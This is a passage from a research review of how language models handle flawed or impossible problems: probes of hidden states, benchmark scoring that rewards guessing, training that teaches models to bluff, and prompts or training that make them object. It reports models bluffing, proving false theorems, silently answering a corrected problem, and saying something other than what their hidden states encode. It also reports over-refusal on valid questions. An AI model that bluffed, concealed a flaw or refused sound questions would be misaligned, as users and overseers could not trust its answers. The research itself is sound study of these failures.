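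The second benchmark, CREPE, contains real questions from a Reddit forum, some of which rest on a false premise. The wording is a much weaker clue there, and the classifier's AUC was only 0.59. The hidden states still gave 0.69 to 0.78, while the models' answers gave at most 0.67 when Wagner asked them directly whether the premises were sound. The hidden states therefore seem to hold some information about false premises beyond the wording, and slightly more than the models' answers do, but far less than the scores on impossible arithmetic would suggest.

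### Missing evidence and other flaws

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, studied questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. Like Du and Hu, they found candidate directions by subtracting one average hidden state from another. But they chose among them by adding each one to the model and measuring how much this raised the probability of the reply "unanswerable", which their prompt explicitly allowed. Their selection method therefore ties the direction to abstaining.

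The direction classified questions well in both models tested, with F1 scores between 76% and 96% on four datasets. It also outperformed a trained classifier on most datasets that had not been used to build the direction, but it scored only 59% to 62% on the false premises in CREPE. Strong steering with it made the models abstain on 96.8% of the unanswerable questions and 95.2% of the answerable ones, so at that strength they barely distinguished between the two.

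Du and Hu had far less success with passages from SQuAD 2.0, one of the same datasets. Adding their direction increased the rate of objections to answerable questions by only 4 to 24 points, and in the 16-model test it reduced the rate of answers to unanswerable questions by 0.4 points. Their prompt gave no option to abstain, and the four models hardly ever abstained without steering. This may explain much of the difference, although the two studies also chose their directions differently.

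A direction found with one kind of flaw doesn't always work for another. In a check on eight earlier models, Du and Hu's mathematics direction separated the false-premise questions of Hu and colleagues with AUCs from 0.59 to 0.90. Behaviour also varies with the flaw. Madiraju (2026) found in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* that models often point out a missing fact but object less when the question supplies an unsupported figure they can calculate with.

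### Flaws that appear only after calculation

None of this shows that a model registers the flaw in a long science problem before it starts to answer. A model can do only a limited amount of computation by the end of the prompt, and in Yang and Wang's beam problem it would have to solve for the shape of the bent beam to find out that the gauge reading is impossible. The singular-matrix results suggest that some calculation is possible before the reply, since the AUC exceeded 0.9 in three of the eight models, but checking whether one of those matrices is singular takes only two multiplications and a subtraction.

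For such problems it makes more sense to read the hidden states while the model is working. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, testing five reasoning models on competition-style mathematics problems with a prompt that allowed "I don't know". The probe became more accurate as the reasoning went on, mostly exceeding 80% by the end. This increase may reflect growing recognition of the flaw, but it could also come from how Liu and colleagues used the probe. At each point they averaged its output over all the reasoning so far, and averaging over more tokens can improve accuracy even if the underlying signal stays the same.

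Xiros and colleagues scored separate stretches of the reasoning and found a different pattern. Their probe for whether the problem was actually unsolvable did better than chance from the start and stayed fairly level. Their probe for how the model would treat the problem improved steadily until the final answer.

The first probe was also much weaker than Du and Hu's, with AUCs from 0.655 to 0.872 across seven models. These figures may be too high, because the researchers pooled several prompts, one of which was used only with unsolvable problems. That prompt warned that the problem was probably unsolvable and named the type of flaw, so a probe could have detected the warning rather than the flaw itself.

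Most of the flaws in these two studies were made by deleting or changing part of the problem text, so a model may spot many of them without calculating. A closer test for the beam problem would compare the hidden state just after the model writes down the 3.49 mm uplift with the hidden state at the same point in the valid twin, where the gauge reading matches the calculation. If a probe could tell the two apart there but not at the end of the prompt, the model would have registered the conflict only by working through the problem.

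## Why do models answer instead of objecting, and can training change it?

The best-supported explanation is that training rewards answers. When researchers train small models only on problems that have answers, the models almost stop saying "I don't know". Adding some unanswerable problems to the training largely reverses this. There are four main explanations, and each makes its own predictions:

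- Tests that score only accuracy give no credit for an objection. If developers tune models to such tests, the models should guess even when they are probably wrong.
- Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces its successful attempts, mostly uses problems that have answers. Objections should become rarer during this training and return if developers add flawed problems.
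- Models read users charitably and treat an odd figure as a typo. They should then answer a corrected problem, and object mainly when no correction is obvious.
- Models write one token at a time and never choose between checking the problem and answering it. An explicit choice should then bring out the objections.

More than one of these can be true, and the first two overlap, because training can use the same scoring rule as a test.

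### Tests that give no credit for an objection

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare models to students who guess in an exam. Suppose a test gives one mark for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 20% chance of being right expects 0.2 marks if it answers and none if it abstains, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer costs *L* marks, a model with probability *p* of being right expects

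p − (1 − p)L

Answering has a positive expected score only if *p*, the model's confidence that its answer is right, is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of one mark, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of three marks, only when it is more than 75% sure. If it is 20% sure, answering gains an average of 0.2 marks when there is no penalty, but loses an average of 0.6 when the penalty is one mark.

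A flawed problem has no right answer, but if the flaw is a misprint on a test, the answer key probably gives the answer to the intended problem. If the 95% accuracy in the F1 question were a misprint on an exam paper, GPT-4 would get full marks for answering 0.874 and none for its objection.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave very little. They also had four leading models answer each factual question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, this raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when each wrong answer lost one mark, but it lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

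The experiment shows what the tests reward, but not that the tests made models behave this way, since nobody trained a model on the two scoring rules. It also concerns uncertainty about facts, whereas a model can be certain that a problem is flawed. Results for o4-mini suggest a link between guessing and failing to object. The model answered almost every question on a factual test, although more than three quarters of its answers were wrong, and it flagged only 4% of the errors in PCBench unasked. However, GPT-6-Astra and Opus 5.5 rejected all 30 of Yang and Wang's harder flawed problems, so developers can evidently produce models that object even while most benchmarks reward guessing.

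### Practice on problems that always have answers

More direct evidence comes from training experiments. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. A program compared each final answer with the key and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Every prompt told the model to give "I don't know" as its final answer if it didn't know, but on these problems that reply always received 0.

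Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. The researchers then repeated the training, but replaced 10% of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. The table compares the two kinds of training. GSM8K contains sound grade-school problems, and AMC23 contains 40 sound competition problems.

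| Model | "I don't know" on unanswerable problems (%), standard → mixed | GSM8K accuracy (%), standard → mixed | AMC23 accuracy (%), standard → mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0 → 79 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

The smallest model learned to decline only when 30% of the problems were unanswerable. For the other three, changing a tenth of the training problems shifted the rate of declining by more than 75 points, which is strong evidence that the mix of problems matters. The training also lowered accuracy on sound problems, especially the competition ones, though the accuracy figures don't show how much of the loss came from needless refusals.

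The score counts only the exact phrase "I don't know", so a model that explained that a number was missing but put something else in the answer box would fail. Part of the original drop may therefore reflect models using the phrase less often, rather than objecting less often. The reward also ignores the reason a model gives. In the paper's main example, someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. The original problem says that the set starts at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that condition, the model trained on the mixed problems correctly says "I don't know", but wrongly claims that infinitely many sets fit. Only four do, and the erased number could be 7, 21, 37 or 40.

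Shi and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions after the mixed training, and take this as evidence that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. But they didn't test it on answerable factual questions, so it may instead have learned to decline everything outside mathematics.

### Does reasoning training have the same effect?

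*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Developers made both reasoning models by training them only to imitate worked solutions. The result therefore shows that a model can pick up the habit of answering from examples alone, though people often cite it as evidence against reinforcement learning.

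Kirichenko and colleagues' better evidence about reinforcement learning comes from Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first stage trains the model to imitate good replies, the second trains it on preferences between pairs of replies, and the last is reinforcement learning on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Abstention fell in the last stage. But on questions that lacked necessary information, the kind closest to many flawed science problems, it had already dropped sharply in the first. The researchers suggest that the imitation data contained few such questions. So the cause may include any training in which nearly every problem has an answer, not only reinforcement learning.

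The results of Ma and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Their mathematics-tuned models were poor at flagging flawed problems, as it predicts, but their reasoning models were the best of all. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored 0.630, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.218. In AbstentionBench, however, a larger Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs did worse than the ordinary version.

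Differences in the kinds of flaw tested may explain part of the disagreement. About 79% of Ma and colleagues' problems contain an incorrect assumption or inconsistent conditions, and only 8% contain an undefined variable. A model that works through a problem at length can run into a contradiction, as when Zaid ends up with −$200, but it can fill in a missing number with a guess and continue. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1 also flagged far fewer errors than DeepSeek-V3 on PCBench, where many of the problems contain contradictions.

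Specialised training may also weaken a model's ability to recognise flaws. Ma and colleagues showed models short phrases such as "there are 2.5 people" and asked whether they made sense. General and reasoning models mostly did well, but several mathematics-tuned models did noticeably worse. When those models don't object to 2.5 people in a word problem, they may not have recognised that anything was wrong.

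### When does training teach a model to bluff?

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how large the reward for objecting has to be. In one of their tasks, a model reads a short Python program and decides whether it is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails. For example, one faulty program computes the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression with *n* − 2 instead of *n* − 1. Given a first term of 1, a step of 2 and *n* = 5, it returns 7 instead of 9, so this input proves the bug.

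They deliberately paid the model for saying "correct" without checking whether it was true. This imitates a test that misses the bug, and it resembles a flawed problem whose answer key still contains a number. Let *b* be the reward for "correct", *r* the reward for a successful demonstration of a bug, and *p* the chance that a demonstration succeeds. On a buggy program, honesty pays better on average if

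pr/b > 1

For the Qwen coding model, *p* was 0.735 before training. If both rewards are 1, an honest attempt earns 0.735 on average and a bluff earns 1. For honesty to be the better choice, the reward for demonstrating a bug must be at least 1.36 times the reward for answering "correct".

The rule worked well in seven sets of experiments with models of up to about 4 billion parameters. No run above the threshold ended with the model bluffing on most items. Runs below it generally collapsed into bluffing, although a few just below the threshold avoided this because the model got better at demonstrating bugs before it stopped trying. Rewarding objections too heavily also did damage. When *pr/b* was 3, the two coding models accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs.

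Sound programs also made honesty harder to learn, because each reward for rightly calling one "correct" made the model more likely to say the same about buggy programs. Honesty fell and then recovered in runs just above the threshold, but rose from the start in the single run that used only buggy programs. If the same happens with science problems, training on sound ones alone would make a model more likely to answer flawed ones.

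In a related task, models judged whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. After training had made them claim that almost everything followed, a linear probe fitted before the training could still read the truth from their hidden states, so the training had changed what the models said without removing the information. This fits Du and Hu's finding that the internal separation between impossible and answerable prompts already exists before instruction tuning. The models in the probe experiment were small and were trained with a scheme designed to reward bluffing, so the experiment shows that training can open a recognition gap, but not how much of the gap in commercial models arises this way.

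### Reading an odd figure as a typo

People often answer the question they think someone meant to ask, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. Ahn and colleagues found examples of this even in a model they had trained to object. When told that the user had acquired −2 moles of magnesium and asked to name C₆H₁₂O₆, it ignored the magnesium and answered "glucose". When asked how many bits represent one hexadecimal digit, it gave the correct answer, 4, although the only options were 1, 2 and 8.

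Reasoning models sometimes guess openly at what the user intended. Fan and colleagues report that when a premise was missing, such models did this repeatedly, going back to the question each time. As described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 and the recent Claude models objected more reliably when a problem had no obvious corrected version, which also fits the idea that models answer the problem they think the user meant.

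Other replies don't look like corrections. Given a ratio of −1:1 between two grades, one of which is 60, Ahn and colleagues' model answered −60. A charitable reader would have dropped the minus sign and said 60. GPT-4's answer of 93 club cards came from plain arithmetic on the impossible figures. In another multiple-choice question, an atom's first two electron shells are full, and the options are 2, 4 and 6 electrons. The model chose 6, although the shells hold 2 and 8, or 10 in total. It may have assumed that one option had to be right, but 6 isn't the answer to any sensible version of the question.

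Charitable reading also doesn't explain why models fail to mention the flaw, since a helpful colleague who assumed that −2 kg was a misprint would normally say so. A better test would present the same flawed problem once as an exam question and once as measurements from a building site. If models are reading charitably, they should correct the exam question and query the measurements.

### Does writing one token at a time prevent the choice?

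Ahn and colleagues argue that models answer flawed problems instead of objecting because of how they generate text. A model picks each token to continue what came before, which in their view conflates deciding what kind of reply to give with deciding what to write in it. Once the model starts calculating, it continues without checking whether the problem makes sense.

Their evidence is the three patterns in GPT-4's replies described earlier, which fit the other explanations as well as they fit this argument. A model that had learned to maximise its test score would also do the arithmetic without objecting. Ahn and colleagues themselves describe one of the patterns as a preference for seeming helpful, which is a different cause.

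The argument also does not easily explain differences between models. All the tested models write one token at a time, both when they answer a problem and when they judge it, yet GPT-4 flagged three times as many flaws unasked as Qwen2.5-72B. If models only lack an opportunity to decide, extended reasoning should help, but DeepSeek-R1 wrote down its doubts early and usually went on to answer. Shi and colleagues trained models to say "I don't know" through rewards alone, without changing how the models generate text. These objections do not rule out a weaker version of the argument, that ordinary training may give a model little practice in deciding whether to check a problem first.

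### Teaching a model to choose first

To provide that practice, Ahn and colleagues built DeIllusionLLM, a version of Qwen2.5-72B that begins every reply with a control token. One token announces an answer, and the other announces a diagnosis, which is a short verdict on whether the question is valid, with a reason. The training used 14,408 questions and went as follows:

1. Give each question to a teacher model twice, once with the solve prompt and once with the direct question.
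2. Turn the first reply into a training example that starts with the answer token, and the second into one that starts with the diagnosis token. Both examples have the same input, the bare question.
3. Train the model on both, giving the diagnosis more weight.

The teacher can be Qwen itself, in which case the model learns from its own judgments. Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the desired tokens a low probability. For an example with *N* tokens after the control token, the loss is

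L = L_control + (1/N)(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N)

In this loss, the control token counts as much as the rest of the reply combined. With the usual average over all tokens, it would make up less than 1% of the loss for a reply of 100 further tokens. The total loss for each question is the loss on the diagnosis plus 0.6 times the loss on the answer.

When Qwen learned from its own judgments, the share of FaultyScience problems it flagged as flawed under the solve prompt rose from 10.8% to 67.8%, still well below the 95% it reached with the direct question. A version that learned from GPT's replies reached only 42.7%. Compared with GPT-4, that version did much better in earth science (60.8% against 37.6%) and biology (46.4% against 31.2%), but hardly differed in physics or computer science and did slightly worse in mathematics and chemistry. A model that chooses to look for flaws may still miss those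 that appear only after some calculation.

The training gives the model little reason to tell flawed questions from valid ones. All of the questions come from the FaultyScience pool, although for most of them only one of the two annotators had judged the question flawed, so some may be valid. Every question also appears with both control tokens. If the model gives the diagnosis token a probability *p*, the control tokens contribute

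−log p − 0.6 log(1 − p)

to the loss, which is lowest at *p* = 1/1.6, or 62.5%. That is the target for every question in the pool, whether it is flawed or not.

Ahn and colleagues tested the model on valid questions from two ordinary benchmarks, using 187 questions about causes from BBH and the 448 hard science questions in GPQA. The table shows which control token the model chose and what it then wrote, in percent. These results seem to be for the version trained on GPT's replies, because the paper compares them with that version's score.

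| Control token | Reply that followed | FaultyScience | BBH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Diagnosis | 51.7 | 5.3 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | Answer | 2.4 | 26.7 | 19.9 |
| Answer | Answer | 20.8 | 60.4 | 80.1 |
| Answer | Diagnosis | 25.1 | 7.5 | 0 |

All the BBH and GPQA questions are valid, but the model chose diagnosis on 32% of the BBH questions and 20% of the GPQA questions. Most of these choices did no harm because the model still gave an answer, as it always did on GPQA. On BBH, however, about 13% of the questions ended in a diagnosis instead of an answer. Some of these diagnoses may have called the question valid, so they weren't necessarily all false alarms, but they still left the user without an answer.

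The table also weakens the case that the method works because of the explicit choice. On FaultyScience, about a third of all diagnoses followed the answer token. The token is clearly somewhat related to the reply, since a diagnosis followed 96% of the diagnosis tokens and 55% of the answer tokens, but on GPQA it made no difference. Ahn and colleagues tested simpler versions of the loss, which worked less well, but those versions kept the control token. Training on the same diagnoses without the token would show whether the choice matters or whether the model just needs examples of objections.

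When Qwen learned from its own judgments, its scores on the ordinary benchmarks barely changed, falling from 80 to 78 correct answers out of 187 on BBH and from 153 to 152 on GPQA. This is reassuring, but BBH is a weak test here. Its questions about causes have yes-or-no answers, so the original model's score of 80 is worse than guessing, and many of its errors may have come from the format.

### Training on examples of good objections

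Ma and colleagues used a simpler method. They wrote replies that point out the flaw in a few clear steps, trained two small Qwen models on them, and tested the models on different problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on flawed problems rose from 41.1% to 49.0%, while its accuracy on the original, unflawed problems fell from 80.3% to 79.9%. The 3-billion-parameter model improved more on flawed problems, from 34.9% to 46.3%, but its accuracy on the original problems fell further, from 70.9% to 67.6%.

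These gains are much smaller than those from Shi and colleagues' mixed training, but the scores measure different things. Ma and colleagues required an explanation and a fix for full marks, whereas Shi and colleagues accepted "I don't know". A user who gets a bare "I don't know" can't tell whether the problem is flawed or just too hard.

*Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a model trained with reinforcement learning that was rewarded both for declining unanswerable questions and for then correctly explaining the difficulty. During training, it declined more of these questions and correctly explained the difficulty more often, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose slightly.

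## Does telling the model to check, or to criticise first, make it speak up?

Models object to flawed problems more often when told to check the problem, and for many models the increase is large. In Yang and Wang's set of single-topic mechanics problems, 13 models together rejected 55% of the flawed problems without a warning and 92% with one. False alarms rose from none to about 5%, mostly because of one weak model. There is far less evidence on whether it helps to make models criticise the problem before solving it, or to ask for the judgment and the solution in separate requests.

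The F1 question shows how the three designs differ:

- With a check instruction, the user asks for the F1 score and adds that the model should check the figures. The model still decides how carefully to check and whether to mention what it finds.
- With a critique-first format, the model has to write down whether the percentages can all hold before it calculates anything. It can't skip the judgment, but it has to make it early.
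- With two separate calls, one conversation asks only whether the question is sound, and another asks only for the F1 score. Someone then has to decide what happens when the two replies disagree.

### How much the wording gives away

Ma and colleagues gave models the vaguest instruction to check, "Please solve these problems with criticism", without mentioning that a problem might be flawed. Ahn and colleagues gave a hint that a question might have issues, but didn't tell the model to look for them.

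In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested models on false mathematical statements presented as theorems to prove. They told the models to identify whether the statement was unprovable, say so clearly, and try to recover a correct problem and solve it. The instruction describes the possible flaw in general terms.

Yang and Wang gave the model a much more detailed warning. They told it that data might be missing, contradictory or physically impossible, that the structure might be unable to carry its load, or that a question might be about something that doesn't exist. Their instruction ended, "If it is flawed, do not solve it."

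They tried this warning on nine pairs of hard mechanics problems, which contain only three kinds of flaw: a beam loaded past collapse, a gauge reading that contradicts the beam's uplift, and a turbine disc spinning above its burst speed. The warning's list covers all three, so although it is general enough for an engineering firm to put in every prompt, it also indicates roughly where to look. A good result with this wording therefore doesn't show that "check the problem" would work as well.

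### A general request for criticism

Ma and colleagues tried their sentence on two models with 7 billion parameters, using the grade-school and secondary-school parts of their benchmark.

| Model | Score on flawed problems (%), without → with | Accuracy on original problems (%), without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.6 → 66.9 | 88.4 → 87.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.1 → 69.5 | 92.0 → 89.9 |

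The instruction contains no information about the flaws, so Qwen's gain of 23 points must come from an ability it already had. With the instruction, Qwen outscored the much larger DeepSeek-V3, which scored 59.7% without it. The gain was also about three times as large as the gain from fine-tuning Qwen on examples of good objections, although the fine-tuned model was tested on a different subset of the problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved less, perhaps because it already tends to question its work as it reasons.

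Some of the gain may come from half marks, which replies earned for describing the flaw vaguely or incompletely. A model told to be critical could earn more of these without properly explaining many more flaws. The small drops in accuracy on the original problems are also hard to interpret, because the figures don't separate false alarms from ordinary mistakes.

Li and colleagues also found large gains from a check instruction on PCBench, but they added it only to flawed problems, so its effect on sound ones is unknown. On the grade-school problems, all seven models without extended reasoning wrote more when told to check, while seven of the eight reasoning models wrote less. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B averaged 1,776 tokens with the instruction, down from 3,629. The instruction can therefore save computation when a reasoning model would otherwise spend many tokens on an impossible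 problem.

### False theorems

Petrov and colleagues took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5-mini rewrote each one to require a proof of something false, and a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad refined or discarded the results. For example, one original problem was to find the difference between the largest and smallest areas of a certain hexagon, and the false version was to prove that the difference is 40. The benchmark has 504 such false problems.

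An AI judge sorted the replies into four groups. The best replies disproved the false statement and recovered the original theorem. Some only recognised that the statement was false, and others solved the original problem without pointing out the error. The rest tried to prove the false statement, which the researchers call sycophancy. The judge matched human labels on 95% of the 250 replies checked.

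Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 did best of the ten models but still tried to prove 29.0% of the false statements. DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, at 70.2%. Whether a model could solve the original problem mattered more here than in Ma and colleagues' study. Among the problems that require a proof, GPT-5 accepted 21.5% of the false versions when it had solved the original and 47.7% when it hadn't.

The check instruction reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved most, by 34.1 points, which would bring its rate down to about 36%. However, the gains came mainly from replies that solved the intended problem without mentioning the error, even though the instruction told the model to state clearly that the problem was unprovable. Such replies were rare for almost every model under the ordinary prompt.

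The rest of the prompt may be partly to blame. It asked the model to recover a correct problem and, unlike the ordinary prompt, to put a final answer in a box. A model that works out the true difference between the hexagon's areas can put that number in the box and never mention the 40. A user who compares the two numbers will notice the discrepancy, but one who wanted a proof of the stated result may think they have one. Petrov and colleagues don't report how the instruction affected performance on the original problems, so we don't know whether it did any harm there.

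The researchers also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100, but this worked less well than asking about the statement itself. o4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 were usually less confident when they accepted a false statement, but two Qwen models were more confident, and gpt-oss-120b's scores were about the same either way. When the researchers generated 16 replies per problem and picked the least confident one, Qwen3-235B accepted false statements 6.4 percentage points less often, while the smaller Qwen model didn't improve noticeably. The score describes the model's confidence in its solution, which can be high because the model never questioned the statement it was proving.

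### Warnings on mechanics problems

Yang and Wang gave their warning to all 14 models on the nine pairs. The warned prompt also replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" in the status field and asked for a type of defect and a reason. The table shows counts out of nine, without and with the warned prompt. A joint success means the model solved the valid twin and rejected the flawed problem.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected | False alarms | Joint successes |
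|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 9 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 9 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 9 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 9 → 9 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 9 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 8 → 9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 7 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 6 → 9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 7 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 9 |
| Opus 5 | 3 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 2 → 9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 1 → 9 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 → 9 | 0 → 3 | 7 → 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6 → 9 | 0 → 2 | 4 → 7 |
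| GPT-5.5 | 9 → 9 | 0 → 2 | 7 → 4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 4 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 → 7 | 5 → 5 | 0 → 0 |

Every model that had missed a flaw without the warning rejected more often with it. Across all 14 models, rejections rose from 82 to 118 out of 126, but joint successes rose by less, from 69 to 92. Five models raised more false alarms.

The warning could not improve GPT-5.5's detection of flawed problems, because the model had already rejected all of them without it. With the warning, it solved four of the valid twins, down from seven. Two false alarms can explain at most two of the three losses, so at least one has another cause, perhaps a wrong answer or one of the stalled connections that Yang and Wang counted as failures. With only nine pairs, a change of three could also be chance.

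The single-topic problems are stronger evidence because they include 20 pairs and a wider range of flaws. The 13 models that took this test rejected 143 of 260 flawed problems without a warning and 239 with one. Opus 4.8 went from 6 to 17 out of 20, and GPT-6-Sol from 13 to 20. The models raised 12 false alarms on the 260 valid twins, eight of them from gpt-oss-120b. The other 12 models raised four between them, while rejecting 88 more flawed problems than they had without the warning.

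A warning raised Haiku 4.5's rejections on the single-topic problems from 3 to 17, with two false alarms, so it could find many of these flaws once told to look. On the nine harder pairs, it rejected four flawed problems and three valid ones, which is little better than guessing. It solved none of the harder valid problems in Yang and Wang's tests, and telling a model to check for a contradiction doesn't help if it can't do the calculation that reveals one.

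It is unclear whether the warning would work as well in other fields. Yang and Wang cite Griot and colleagues (2025) for similar failures on altered and unanswerable medical questions, but the warning's list includes structures that cannot carry their loads, so it would need to be rewritten for medicine.

### Did the models notice more, or just report it differently?

The warned prompt could raise rejection by making a model look for flaws, or by telling it what to do about a flaw it would have noticed anyway. The first-run labels from Yang and Wang's AI classifiers help to separate these effects for five Claude models. Across the nine flawed problems, the table totals the flaws each model stated without a warning, whether or not it rejected the problem. It then gives rejections without a warning, with the instruction alone, with the new status field alone, and with both.

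| Model | Flaws stated, no warning | Rejected, no warning | Instruction alone | Status field alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 9 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Opus 5 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Total (of 45) | 29 | 18 | 43 | 43 | 44 |

Opus 5 had already stated all nine flaws without a warning, so its rise from three rejections to nine was entirely a change in how it reported them. Opus 4.8 had stated only two and Sonnet 5 none. The warning must have led these two models to make new checks, draw better conclusions from checks they had already made, or disclose flaws they had left out. In 11 of the 26 extra rejections with the full warning, the model had already stated the flaw without a warning.

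When only the instruction not to solve flawed problems was added, Opus 5 chose "cannot solve" for all nine flawed problems, even though the status field still had only the options "solved" and "cannot solve". The lack of a "flawed" option therefore can't fully explain why it had marked repaired problems as solved. The instruction may have been enough to stop it from answering a corrected version of the problem.

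The instruction alone and the status field alone each totalled 43 out of 45, so close to the maximum that a real difference between them would hardly show. The two also overlap, because the new field shows the model what to look for by listing five types of defect to choose from, including contradictory data and physical impossibility. With either part alone, the five models raised no false alarms and had about as many joint successes as with both (40 with the instruction, 38 with the field and 39 with the full warning).

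Another weakness is that Yang and Wang tested the separate parts about a day and a half after the other two conditions, and a model's behaviour can change in that time. The delay is a serious concern for Opus 5, because it rejected all nine of these problems in one of its later runs when given no warning. Its nine rejections with the instruction alone could have happened without the instruction.

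The objection is much weaker for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. When Yang and Wang repeated the plain solve prompt shortly afterwards, Opus 4.8 still rejected only 9 of 30 flawed problems and Sonnet 5 none of 16. Ordinary variation is therefore unlikely to explain why Opus 4.8 went from one rejection to nine, or Sonnet 5 from none to seven. In a larger test, run alongside the plain prompt, the status field also raised rejection in both models.

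### Writing the criticism first

None of these experiments required the model to write a critique before solving the problem. Yang and Wang told the model to check "before solving", but the status came at the end of the reply. A direct test of order would keep the models, the pairs of problems and the question about flaws the same, and change only whether the written judgment comes before or after the solution.

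The order of judgment and answer probably matters. A model that must write a judgment can't skip the check, as GPT-4 appears to have done with the F1 question. It also makes the judgment before it has written an answer that could bias it. An early judgment should work well for flaws visible in the text, such as two different percentages for the German books.

An early judgment could do harm when a flaw appears only after calculation. In the beam problem, a model that writes that the data look consistent and then calculates the uplift has to contradict itself. Sonnet 5's reply shows the danger, since it relied on the gauge and returned numbers for a beam in full contact. Rahman and colleagues' one-word test is consistent with this, because four models recognised fewer flaws when asked for an immediate verdict than when they solved the problem.

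Reasoning models complicate the comparison because they can work through the problem before starting the visible reply, so a judgment at the top of the reply may come after a complete solution. Order should matter most for models that do their working in the reply itself.

### Judging and solving in separate calls

FaultyScience provides the closest comparison between adding a hint to the solve prompt and asking separately whether the problem is flawed. GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B caught about nine in ten flaws when asked directly, roughly twice as many as with the hint. A program that asked the direct question first, and requested a solution only if the model found no flaw, would therefore have stopped most of the flawed questions before the model answered them.

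This probably exaggerates the advantage of separate calls. The hint was weak, a reply to the solve prompt had to do more to count as successful, and Ahn and colleagues didn't ask the direct question about valid problems. A program that blocks every problem the model calls flawed also blocks the valid ones it misjudges, so the user loses answers that the solve prompt would have given. Showing the user both the objection and the solution would avoid this, but the user would then have to decide which to believe.

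Petrov and colleagues tested two systems that use extra model calls to judge solutions instead of problems. In one, the model writes four replies and then picks the best by comparing them in pairs. With this system, Qwen3-4B accepted about 50% of false statements, down from 55.6%, and Qwen3-235B accepted about 57%, down from 65.1%. Both models could have done far better, because they often passed over a reply among the four that didn't accept the false statement.

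The instructions for these comparisons help explain why. They listed skipped steps, overgeneralisation, missing cases and obscure theorems as faults to penalise, but did not mention that the statement itself might be false. A long, apparently careful proof of a false statement can do well by those criteria, while a short reply that rejects the statement may look incomplete. A separate call can only be expected to catch flaws in the problem if its prompt includes an instruction to check the problem.

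In the other system, the model wrote a solution and then repeatedly checked and revised it. Qwen3-4B's rate fell by 12.5 points to 43.1%, close to what perfect selection among four replies would have achieved with a similar amount of computation. Qwen3-235B improved by 7.6 points, slightly less than with selection. Criticism after a first attempt can therefore help, but these results can't show whether criticism before it would help more. Repeated checking also gives the model several chances to notice the error, so order is not the only difference from a single reply.

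### Does it matter whose text the model is checking?

A system that asks a model to review its own work depends on the model's willingness to find fault with it. Yang and Wang cite Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2026) among the evidence that models struggle to repair their own reasoning errors. Petrov and colleagues tested a related weakness. They asked the model to suggest an interesting theorem, replaced its reply with a false theorem from their benchmark so that it looked like the model's own, and then asked the model to prove it. Models accepted false statements more often than in the ordinary test, by up to 15.6 points.

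This fits the idea that models trust their own text too much, but the request for a proof also changed. In the ordinary test, the prompt told the model to state clearly when it was unsure of a step, and said that admitting uncertainty was much better than making false claims. The prompt in the conversation left this out and asked only for a full proof with every step explained, which may account for some of the increase. A test of authorship alone would use the same request in both cases and change only who appears to have proposed the theorem.

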